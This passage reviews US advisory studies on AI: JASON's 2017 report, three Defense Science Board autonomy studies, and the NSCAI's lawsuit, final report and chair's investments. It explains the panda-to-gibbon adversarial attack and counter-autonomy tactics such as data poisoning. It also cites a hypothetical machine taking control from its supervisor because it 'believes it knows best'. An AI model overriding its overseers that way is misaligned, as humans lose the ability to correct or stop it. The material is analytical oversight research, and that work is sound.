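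This is correct about the three machines, but a machine can be dangerous without choosing its own purpose, because it can pursue a goal that people gave it in a way they did not foresee. The comparison with rule-following also works less well for systems that learn, which the Pentagon expected to use in combat at faster than human speed. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows, and JASON explained in a later chapter that people can't fully read them afterwards.

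JASON's conclusion about spending is much better supported than its conclusion about danger. A sponsor can reasonably keep its spending on a research area modest if that area is not advancing quickly and others are. But slow progress does not rule out a danger that is real and far away. Hawking had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" without saying when anyone would build it, and I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines did not depend on a date either. JASON answered with the state of current research and with a statement by a panel of prominent AI researchers that AI was not an "imminent threat to humankind". That panel was considering only the period up to 2030.

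JASON may have been right about what most computer scientists believed, but it cited no survey of their views, so readers cannot check the claim from the report.

### The "ilities"

JASON was much more worried about whether neural networks would work properly than about general AI. Engineers use "ilities" for qualities such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. JASON added "debug-ability", or how easily someone can find and fix a fault, and "attackability", or how easily an enemy can cause one. It judged deep learning weak on all of these and thought this could be an obstacle to military use, especially in lethal systems.

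JASON borrowed the computer scientist Mary Shaw's 1990 description of how a technology matures. Talented individuals first practise it as a craft. Companies then sell it, using methods found by trial and error. It becomes professional engineering only when a science explains why the methods work. JASON placed AI early in the commercial stage.

JASON thought it might be intrinsically difficult to turn neural networks into professionally engineered products, even with more time, because it considered a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable". Programmers can write the code that runs a network to any standard they like, but the network's behaviour also depends on millions or billions of weights set by training. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree on unusual cases.

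Its main example came from an experiment by Goodfellow and two colleagues. A network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint, noise-like pattern at a strength of 0.007. People still saw the same panda, but the network now identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The weighted sum inside a neuron helps explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 3 million numbers. Suppose a neuron receives all of them, each with a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by 3,000,000 × 0.007 × 0.001 = 21. Random shifts of the same size would nearly cancel, typically changing the sum by only about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why random testing can easily miss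 a weakness that an attacker can find.

JASON wrote that a network with so many dimensions would always have pockets of misclassified inputs. A company that sorts holiday photographs could tolerate these errors, but the Pentagon probably could not. JASON suggested putting the network inside a larger system, where more conventional software would supervise it. It also advised the Pentagon to test systems beyond the conditions in which it expected to use them, because the training data might not match the real world and some errors are far worse than others.

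These concerns overlap with the ones JASON dismissed. The sponsor had asked whether people could be sure that AI systems would do what they wanted, and JASON essentially answered that they could not yet be sure. People who worry about losing control of advanced AI start from the same problem but assume a more capable machine. JASON treated the problem as one of unreliable weapons and did not consider what would happen if AI became much more capable before engineers solved it.

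### Recommendations and reactions

JASON made six recommendations to the Pentagon's leaders:

- Follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, including but not limited to deep learning.
- Support a discipline of AI engineering, with a focus on the ilities.
- Keep research on AGI modest, and give significant support to AI that augments people.
- Save and label the department's own large sets of data for research.
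- Give researchers central access to labelled data and to large clusters of graphics processors.
- Look for breakthrough uses of AI in small devices, and consider paying for special chips to run it.

The first public account was Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. He wrote that sentient machines were far in the future and might never exist, a stronger claim than JASON had made. But he wrote more about how hard it is to check neural networks, and quoted the warning about lethal systems.

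Other coverage focused on the threat to humanity. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented a remark about what most computer scientists thought as a general assurance. Its reporter also asked outside experts. Andrew Owen Martin, the secretary of a British society for AI research, went further than JASON, saying that AGI was not even possible and comparing hope for it to planning a tunnel to the moon.

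Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's future, agreed with JASON that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term. He was more concerned about autonomous weapons and wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race in them. He took the long-term danger seriously but still accepted most of what JASON wrote about the present.

Aftergood told Motherboard that JASON reports gave Pentagon officials a "reality check" but did not set policy. A Defense Department spokesperson said officials read all the reports and considered them carefully when making investment decisions. These comments do not show whether the department changed its spending on AGI.

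### What the text reveals about the authors' reasons

The space for authors on the report's cover form is blank. JASON named a contact at MITRE, Richard Potember, who did not answer Motherboard's questions. The public therefore doesn't know how many members took part or whether any of them worked on AI. According to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an archival database, JASON's steering committee chooses the members, which does not ensure that a panel includes someone who disagrees with the rest.

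The report's text offers some evidence that the sponsor did not dictate the answer. Welby's office had written that the department must develop a science of AGI, but JASON advised the department to spend modestly on it. Other conclusions were more welcome. The office funded basic research, and JASON told the department to maintain a strong programme of basic research in AI. JASON also assured the department, which was buying more and more unmanned weapons, that the public's fear of killer robots was confused. An honest panel could have reached all these conclusions on the merits, and the text cannot show whether the sponsor's wishes affected any of them.

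The text also can't show whether the members agreed with one another. Several people seem to have written it without reconciling the parts. In the summary, self-driving cars are "limited less by technology than by policy", but in the chapter on military uses, they are only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions, and a military version would need at least a decade of hard work. The word "uninformed" might have been the whole panel's settled view, or one member's phrase that nobody else objected to. Drafts or notes of the discussion with Russell could settle this, but JASON has published neither.

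JASON may also have treated the fragility of neural networks more carefully than general AI because it prefers questions it can answer with equations. Fragility is such a question, and JASON handled it well. A physicist can calculate much less about the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built. This explanation is plausible, though JASON never gave it.

### The 2019 contract dispute and JASON's later work on AI

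JASON has always needed another organization to run its contract. According to SNAC, the Institute for Defense Analyses ran it until 1972 and the Stanford Research Institute until 1982, and MITRE took over in 1983. By the 2010s MITRE had a five-year umbrella contract with the Pentagon, and any federal agency could order a JASON study by adding a task to that contract.

That contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. An official quoted in Aftergood (2019), *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, said the Pentagon had invited bids for a new five-year contract and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March, according to the official, it cancelled the competition and offered a contract for a single study instead. The official did not know why, and the Pentagon's research office at first refused to discuss it. Nothing on the public record connects the decision with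 the AI report.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, still had JASON studies under way. It announced in April that it would hire MITRE to run the panel until the end of January 2020, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). In a 3 May letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, members of Congress from both parties warned that cancelling the contract could damage national security and asked for a permanent solution.

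The NNSA contract that kept JASON going was smaller than the Pentagon arrangement it replaced. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reported that the money would cover eight months and three studies on nuclear security. Defense Daily reported that the agency extended the contract in January 2020 for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement.

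By then Congress had ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The order, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, included work on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". Congress did not mention AI, but the wording would allow the Pentagon to ask JASON about its dangers again. The panel was still operating in May 2026, when the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage it once MITRE's contract expired on 27 August. The Pentagon limited the search to federally funded research centres and university-affiliated centres to keep the research unbiased, according to HigherGov's copy of the notice.

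No JASON study of AGI or the risks of advanced AI since 2017 appears to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' archive contains one later JASON report on AI, from December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services had asked how AI would shape health care, and JASON looked at uses possible within ten years. The newest report in the archive, from January 2022, is about computer chips that can withstand radiation.

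JASON may well have studied AI since then without the public knowing, because even its unclassified reports can be withheld. Aftergood reported that the Department of Agriculture refused a request for an unclassified JASON study of crop forecasts, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. A 2018 satellite study for the National Reconnaissance Office was unclassified until someone asked for a copy, and the government then classified it.

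## What the Defense Science Board's studies say about autonomy

The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon on AI in drones, submarines and command posts, the kind of system that nobody described to JASON. It published three studies: *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) and *Counter Autonomy* (2020). The under secretary of defense in charge of buying weapons sponsored the first two, and the under secretary in charge of research sponsored the third.

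| | 2012 study | 2016 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | March 2010 | November 2014 | June 2018 |
| Chairs | Robin Murphy, Texas A&M University; James Shields, Draper Laboratory | Ruth David, consultant; Paul Nielsen, Software Engineering Institute | James Carlini, Leidos; Mark Maybury, Stanley Black & Decker |
| Members, with chairs | 12 | 59 | 12 |
| Main finding | The services underused autonomy they already had | Autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value | The Pentagon had few plans to counter other countries' autonomous systems, except drones |
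| Released | Whole report | Whole report | Executive summary, with one recommendation withheld |

### Why the services were slow to use autonomy

In the terms of reference for the 2012 study, the under secretary assumed that the military should use more autonomy. The task force was asked to identify missed opportunities, chances for "more aggressive application", and barriers, including "failures of imagination". It also had to anticipate new vulnerabilities, especially ones an enemy could exploit, and produce a roadmap for realizing the battlefield potential of autonomous systems "as rapidly and efficiently as possible".

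Six of the 12 members worked at universities or the Air Force Academy. Three worked for the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The other three were a consultant, a DARPA official and Shields, whose laboratory develops guidance systems. All 24 briefings came from the armed services, other Pentagon offices, manufacturers, a trade association for unmanned vehicles or a private consultant.

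The task force found that the services were neglecting techniques that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. It blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which had forced the Pentagon to send out unmanned systems before they were ready. None had completed formal operational testing before it went into use, and troops often learned to work with them while in combat. Many operators therefore did not trust the machines to work as intended.

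The study's most original part is its criticism of *levels of autonomy*. Earlier studies had ranked machines on a scale from full human control to full independence, and engineers had used it to plan development. The task force advised the Pentagon to abandon the scale. For example, a drone might hold its course by itself while one person aims its camera and another decides whether to fire. No single level describes that drone, and the division of work may change when it returns and lands itself.

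The task force wanted designers to decide explicitly which jobs belong to the computer and which to people, for each rank from drone operator to mission commander and for each phase of a mission. It also wanted them to record what the whole system loses when one part improves. For example, a computer that finds the best plan for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones, a weakness engineers call *brittleness*. The task force connected new kinds of failure in more autonomous weapons with deaths from friendly fire, and cited research on the Patriot air defence system in the Iraq war.

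In its 2012 study, the Defense Science Board wrote that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this misperception was slowing adoption. JASON later objected to the word for the same reason. The board said that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". The Federation of American Scientists repeated this in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), adding that the board was not calling for Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, "at this time". The board's statement reasonably described the drones of 2012, but it could not guarantee that later designers would keep people in charge.

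### The "tipping point"

Frank Kendall, the next sponsor, ordered the second study in a memo of 17 November 2014, according to Inside Defense. According to *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014), he asked which activities machines could not yet perform autonomously, when human intervention was required, what limited the use of autonomy, and how the Pentagon might overcome those limits over the next two decades.

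About a quarter of the 59 members, including David, were listed as private consultants, with no indication of who their clients were. Another 16 worked for nonprofit or government-funded research organizations, including six at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and others at MITRE and Los Alamos. Seven came from civilian universities, five from defence contractors including Boeing and Lockheed, and four from Amazon, Google and IBM. The 25 briefers included Kendall himself, military commanders, engineers and two researchers from think tanks, but nobody from an organization campaigning against autonomous weapons.

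The panel defined autonomy more strictly than the 2012 task force, which had counted automatic functions as autonomy. The panel classed machines that follow fixed rules as automated only. To be autonomous, a machine had to choose among courses of action to reach a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation, and stay within the authority people had delegated to it.

The panel concluded that autonomy had "attained a 'tipping point' in value", but admitted that this was difficult to quantify. Most of its evidence was commercial. American and Japanese companies had invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014, and the study devoted a full page to Amazon's use of automated recommendations and warehouse robots as its revenue grew. The Pentagon owned more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40% of its fleet, but people still controlled the vast majority of its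 unmanned systems remotely. This is good evidence of rapid commercial progress but much weaker evidence of a turning point in war, where, as the panel pointed out, an intelligent enemy tries to make the machine fail.

The study made 26 recommendations. Eleven concerned the department as a whole, such as new methods for testing software that learns, and "immediate action" to counter adversaries' autonomy. The panel thought these mattered far more than any single programme and, because budgets were tight, recommended no major new ones. Instead it proposed ten trial projects:

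- software agents that give warning of cyberattacks
- sensors that analyse their own data on board
- rapid analysis of seized computers and phones
- automatic sharing of radio frequencies
- undersea vehicles that find and clear mines
- automated responses to cyberattacks
- undersea vehicles that lay or act as mines
- a team of ten or more small aircraft to support ground troops
- software that predicts which supplies forces will need
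- a robotic warehouse for rapid deployments

The undersea mining project included an experiment with a minefield of "autonomous lethal" vehicles. Five "stretch problems" followed, which were more ambitious. They included swarms of cheap robots and a system to give early warning of social movements around the world. Another would speed up the master plan for air attacks, which then took as many as 50 people 12 hours to write, so that the whole daily order could be ready within an hour.

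### When to trust a machine

The panel called trust the core issue in getting the military to use more autonomy. It wanted operators' trust to match how well a machine is working at the time. Otherwise, they will either trust it too much and let it act where it is likely to fail, or trust it too little and ignore it when it is right.

The panel listed several properties that make it hard to trust a machine the right amount, though it did not say which lead to too much trust and which to too little. Some would probably lead to too much. When an enemy feeds it false satellite positions, for instance, a machine may not detect that it has left the conditions its designers planned for. It then gives the operator no warning and no reason to doubt it. A machine that keeps learning can also drift away from the behaviour that testers approved.

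Other properties would probably lead to too little trust. A neural network may reach a correct answer in a way no person would, using data from sensors that people lack, and a careful commander may reject advice that the machine cannot explain. Clumsy controls make it harder to question the machine. People and machines can also work towards different goals without the people realizing it. The panel mentioned airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was acting to abort the landing.

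The panel's main demand was that people or other machines be able to tell easily whether a system is inside its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions in which it works reliably, and be able to act if it is not. The system should therefore show its current state, make its next steps predictable, let others correct or stop it, and keep a permanent record of its reasoning. The panel suggested giving each machine a training history, like a soldier's service record, and having people and machines rehearse together. *Red teams*, groups that play the enemy, would attack the design at every stage.

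These demands are sensible but hard to meet. A machine that monitors itself has to detect its own mistakes, and the network in JASON's panda example gave a wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. People are not a dependable backup either. The panel noted that someone busy with another task does badly when suddenly asked to take over and diagnose a complicated fault, and that cyberattacks can require a response too fast for any human involvement. It proposed that machines give better explanations of their actions, but an explanation doesn't help much if there is no time to read it before the damage is done.

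### Catastrophic failures

The Federation of American Scientists rightly observed in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the board had not considered catastrophic failures "in any depth". The study mentions "potential perils" and "high-regret outcomes", including attacks that hit civilians or friendly troops, but its chapter on trust does not trace any such disaster from cause to consequence.

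The panel came close to discussing loss of control in its section on cyber security. It wrote that designers might allow a machine to take control from its human supervisor, such as when it "believes it knows best" or has received contradictory orders. People would then call the machine "out of control", which the panel considered "literally correct, but emotionally loaded". Such a takeover need not be a loss of control in the AI safety sense, because people might easily regain command. But the panel did not discuss what would happen if they could not. Elsewhere, a table lists the ability to define goals and general-purpose reasoning among capabilities that "may be available long term". In the text around the table, the panel did not say whether its methods for supervising machines would still work on a system with those abilities.

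The panel knew about the warnings from Hawking and others. It wrote that prominent scientists were "attempting to promulgate the notion of dire consequences", and worried that a backlash could delay even harmless military uses. It recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition, policy and public affairs offices anticipate "cultural objections". The panel treated the danger as a problem of public acceptance and did not examine whether the scientists' warnings had merit.

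Kendall's remit gave the panel room to discuss catastrophic failures but hardly encouraged it to. His question about when human intervention is required could have led to a chapter on disasters. He also wanted the panel to explore the "technological and social" bounds on autonomy, but he went on to ask how to overcome them. Tucker had hoped that the study would confirm or refute some of the worst fears about AI, which went beyond the memo. The 2012 remit was more open on this point, since it included the vulnerabilities of relying on "large-scale, pervasive autonomous systems".

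The remit only partly explains the omission. JASON's sponsor had not asked about existential risk either, but JASON offered an opinion anyway. The 59 people on the Defense Science Board study could likewise have written a few pages on how an autonomous weapon might start a fight that nobody wanted, since Kendall's questions did not rule it out.

### Countering other countries' machines

The third study was about defeating an enemy's autonomous systems. Inside Defense reported that James MacStravic first ordered it while he was acting head of acquisition. Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research, ordered it again in June 2018. The task force had to look 30 years ahead and cover land, sea, air, space and computer networks.

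It defined *counter-autonomy* as anything that makes an autonomous system fail in its mission. Its examples included shooting the system down, confusing its sensors, corrupting the data it learns from and making its operator lose trust in it. The last example exploits the 2016 study's main concern, which was trust. An enemy can stop a reliable system from being used by making it look unreliable, without damaging it.

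The task force "struggled to find" American programmes for countering autonomous systems other than drones. It recommended a senior official to lead this work, red teams, a mock enemy force with its own autonomous systems, and rules for making American AI harder to attack. It also called for more recruitment and faster security clearances.

The public can read only the executive summary. The third of its six recommendations, on intelligence, has only the words "Sensitive content – N/A" under its heading. In its list of reports, the Defense Science Board tells readers who want the final version to contact the board. The summary gives almost no evidence for its conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were or whether the full report considers accidents.

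The panel for the 2016 study met in closed session for two weeks in August 2015. The Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015) cited the legal exemptions for classified matters and confidential commercial information. The public could later read the whole report but could not hear the members debate it.

### What the series can show

The three reports are good evidence that the board's framing was stable. Between 2010 and 2020 the sponsors changed, a new president took office and deep learning transformed AI, but in every report the board saw the main risks as moving too slowly, fielding machines that nobody trusted, and facing an enemy who used or attacked autonomous systems. In 2012 it found "little evidence" of planning to counter enemy systems, and in 2020 it found almost the same thing. Either the Pentagon had done little in the meantime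 apart from its work on drones, or the board was still looking at the problem in the same way.

The series can't show whether the remit caused this, because the membership was also stable. Five of the 12 members from 2012 returned for the 2016 study. Ten of the 12 members of the counter-autonomy task force, including all four chairs of the earlier reports, had worked on the 2016 study. One way to separate the two influences would be to give the same people a different question.

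In October 2023 the under secretary for research ordered a Defense Science Board study of generative AI, which produces text and images. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023) again covered how to adopt the technology faster, but also how to ensure that it "does not cause unintended harm". The task force had at most 12 months from its start date, but no report from it appears to be public.

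### The ethics principles and the merged board

The Pentagon's best-known advice on preventing harm from AI came from a different panel, the Defense Innovation Board, which the department founded in 2016 to bring in ideas from business. Its members included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2019 the board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This meant that people should remain answerable for what a system does, avoid unintended bias, be able to understand how the system works, test it for defined uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020.

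Traceability and governability overlap with what the Defense Science Board asked for in 2016. That board had presented them mainly as ways to get commanders to use the machines, while the Defense Innovation Board later presented them as duties.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. Instead, it directs the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. The omission suggests that the department's leaders no longer consider the principles a priority, though it doesn't repeal them. One former official told Washington Technology that the policy was "window dressing" as long as testing standards remained high. In May 2025, the Pentagon had halved the office that oversees the services'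 testing, but the same official thought this was not a problem in itself because the services do the initial tests.

On 29 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, merged the two boards into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) attributed delays to "indecisive overlapping groups". In a later announcement, the department promised "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations. The merger may well save time, but the Pentagon will less often hear two boards disagree, and outsiders will have fewer parallel reports to compare.

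That second announcement brought the board to 33 appointees. Most of the people who wrote the autonomy reports are not among them, but at least three appointees were members of the 2016 study: Michael Anastasio, Victoria Coleman and James Gosler, whose name the department misspelled. Two others, James Geurts and Bradford Tousley, had briefed the study.

The board's first tasks have little to do with AI. Its closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026 dealt with a question from Congress about whether to add a missile test site and an army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, to the Pentagon's list of major test ranges. The other task the Department of Defense has announced is to speed up and secure software delivery. Neither the announcements nor the meeting notice mentions a study of AI or the generative AI task force's unfinished work.

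## What court records and disclosures show about the NSCAI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) did most of its early work in private, and much of what the public knows about that work comes from a lawsuit filed in 2019 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington. EPIC obtained thousands of pages of records, including emails in which the chairman, Eric Schmidt, suggested what the commission should write. No comparable records are public for JASON's study of general AI or the Defense Science Board's studies of autonomy.

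### The remit and the commissioners

Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018, in the annual act that authorizes defence spending. The act required the commission to study the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defence. It had to cover subjects including American competitiveness, investment in research, ethics, privacy and the risks of military AI, such as the escalation of a conflict. The commission could therefore discuss dangers, but Congress had already decided that the country should advance AI and left the commission to work out how.

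The act also defined AI, in five overlapping ways. The commission printed them in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its final report:

- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that improves as it learns from data
- a system that solves tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action"
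- a system "designed to think or act like a human"
- a set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
- a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals

The third definition is broad enough to include AGI, so the commission could have studied AGI at length without going beyond its remit.

The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one commissioner apiece. The secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce chose one. NSCAI's list names the commissioners and most of their employers.

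| Commissioner | Position or background | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, chair | Schmidt Futures; former head of Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work, vice chair | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
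| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel, an investment firm backed by the CIA | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
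| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, an investment firm | Secretary of commerce |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | Secretary of defense |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | National Academies board on army research | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
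| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud | Secretary of defense |

The law balanced the appointments by party but not by occupation. Four commissioners worked for companies that sell cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI runs. Republicans picked two of them, a Democrat picked one, and the Pentagon picked the fourth. Three more, including Schmidt, invested in technology companies for a living or ran firms that did. No commissioner worked for a civil liberties group. Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, so at least one commissioner had thought hard about existential risk.

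### The lawsuit

EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission that September. Neither had released any when EPIC sued on 27 September. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings in private, according to EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019). In October the judge, Trevor McFadden, refused to order the records' immediate release because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

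The government first argued that the commission was not an agency and so was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. McFadden (2019) rejected this argument in December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used nearly the same words to set up the commission. In the same defence bill, Congress had exempted another temporary body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from the act, but did not exempt the NSCAI. The commission began releasing records in January 2020, and in March the court told it to process 800 pages a month.

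The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the commission did not have to obey the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) and open its meetings. McFadden disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second ruling (2020), issued on 1 June. He found that federal law has two definitions of an agency, and that the commission met only the broader one, which governs requests for records. The narrower one requires substantial independent authority, which the commission lacked because it could not compel witnesses or make binding decisions. Its job was to review and recommend, as an advisory committee does.

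The government also argued that the commission was exempt because FACA does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The law did class the commissioners as federal employees, but McFadden held that they were temporary, because the commission was, and intermittent, because they had other jobs and the full commission met only every other month. Otherwise, he reasoned, an agency could avoid FACA by putting private citizens on its payroll for a short time.

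The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, about seven months before it approved its final report. By July 2021, the only unresolved issue in the case was who would pay EPIC's lawyers. The parties settled that month, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

### What the records contained

EPIC described each batch of documents as it arrived. In one internal report on China, an unnamed writer called the consequences of Chinese surveillance "draconian", but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI and said streets "carpeted with cameras" were good infrastructure for smart cities. EPIC found only one reference to AI's risks to privacy in the papers of the closed working groups. An outside presentation promoted software that screens job applicants and wearable devices that measure how employees move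 and talk. Advice the commission received in early 2019 on how to run a commission contained no recommendations about openness.

EPIC, a party to the case, chose these examples from thousands of pages, and a paper's presence in the commission's files doesn't show that the commission agreed with it. The records are better evidence of who had access to the commission than of its views. Before its interim report of November 2019, the commission held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others, and did not ask for the public's views.

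The emails come closest to showing influence. In one published by EPIC (2021), Schmidt sent the staff a list of points to add. He wrote that the leading chipmaker was TSMC in Taiwan, that the commission "should say something" about American and Chinese worries over this, and that the United States needed a disaster plan in case its overseas supply stopped. He also wanted a mention of hardware accelerators, chips built to speed up AI. The commission later recommended heavy public investment in chipmaking. But many people in Washington feared losing access to Taiwanese chips, so the staff might have written the same passage without him.

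The lawsuit may have changed the commission's advice. In the interim report, according to EPIC, the commission criticized Europe's data protection law and called for more "government access to data on Americans". In the final report, which followed public meetings and a call for comments, it recommended several privacy protections. But the commission had already urged strict privacy rules for coronavirus contact-tracing apps in early May 2020, and it had asked for public comments a few days before the FACA ruling, so it might have moved in this direction without the lawsuit. Court records establish dates and texts but rarely show why someone changed a draft, and the government could still withhold deliberations and classified material.

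### The final report

The commissioners approved the report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to a press release that Datanami reprinted as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's *The Final Report* runs to 756 pages and includes 16 chapters of advice, with "Blueprints for Action" that contain draft laws and executive orders. The drafts made the advice unusually easy to adopt, since a congressional aide could copy the text into a bill.

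The commission treated AI mainly as a contest with China. The Washington Times (2021) reported that it called China an "AI peer" and wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition". NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that the government "is not organizing or investing to win", and that a few more research grants and Pentagon jobs would not be enough. The commission wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that troops would have basic digital skills and the data and software to use AI routinely in training and operations.

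The commission's largest spending figure was for AI research outside defence, a budget it wanted to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025, and a 40% tax credit for building chip factories in the United States, to keep American chips two generations ahead of China's. It added that "if anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make".

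#### Weapons and testing

The commission declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander authorizes their use. It believed the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this compliance. It also thought a ban would be hard to define and verify, and that Russia and China would probably break any promise they made.

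The point about verification is serious, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a human decision. But it is an argument against a particular treaty and does not show that the weapons are safe. The commission's confidence in the Pentagon's procedures fits poorly with its chapter on the technology, where it acknowledged that neural networks are opaque and can absorb bias from their training data without anyone knowing. It also acknowledged that they generalize badly when conditions differ from those in training, and war constantly produces such conditions.

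The commission worried that AI could start or worsen a war by accident. Two sides' systems might react to each other unexpectedly and escalate a crisis before leaders could stop it. It therefore recommended that the United States publicly declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same. In another chapter, on "justified confidence" in AI, it called for testing throughout a system's life, clear human responsibility for the results, and more research on making systems robust.

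The commission recommended four measures for the government's domestic use of AI: assessments of risks and effects, an independent auditor, a stronger role for the federal privacy board and a task force to consider legal limits. EPIC welcomed these measures but objected that the commission had proposed no binding limits of its own for Congress to pass. The objection is fair, because an agency can complete a risk assessment and then carry on as planned, which a legal prohibition would prevent.

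#### More general AI

The commission listed "more general artificial intelligence" as one of five directions for research over the next decade, along with human-machine teams, new ways of learning, smaller devices and better reasoning. It wrote that AI so far had "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities. It presented generality as a goal for scientists, and its concern about losing control was mostly about escalation in war.

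This was similar to JASON's view of the science in 2017, but the commission was more cautious about prediction. It wrote that forecasting AI was difficult, and that five years earlier few people would have expected systems to write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". JASON had heard its briefings five years earlier, in the summer of 2016. But the commission did not ask what another surprise of that size would mean for safety. Neither the remit nor a lack of expertise fully explains this, since the legal definition covered human-like systems and Matheny knew the arguments about extinction. The reason may be that Congress had asked about competitiveness and defence, and a distant danger that China would share did not fit easily into a report about how to outcompete it.

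### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt left Google's parent company, Alphabet, in June 2019, a few months after the commission began meeting. A month later his venture capital firm invested in Rebellion Defense, a new company that sold AI software to the military, and he joined its board. The journalist Jonathan Guyer, who reported this in the American Prospect, also found that Rebellion's website had biographies for other people but only a link for Schmidt, to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon panel he then chaired.

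Most commissioners' financial disclosures were between 7 and 11 pages long, and Schmidt's was 38. The government withheld Schmidt's form, according to a later article by EPIC. Two years after the commission finished, Schmidt (2023) wrote in a form for a House committee that he had "numerous investments" and was a director, officer or adviser of companies including Rebellion, the AI and quantum company SandboxAQ and the data firm Civis Analytics.

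Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) made the most detailed accusation, in a letter to the defense secretary that relied mostly on press reports. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, and that the commission's recommendations could enrich those companies. They included Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was chairman, and Rebellion, which the Air Force had selected to receive "up to $950 million" for work on a system for sharing battlefield data. That figure was a ceiling on possible orders, so Rebellion might have earned far less.

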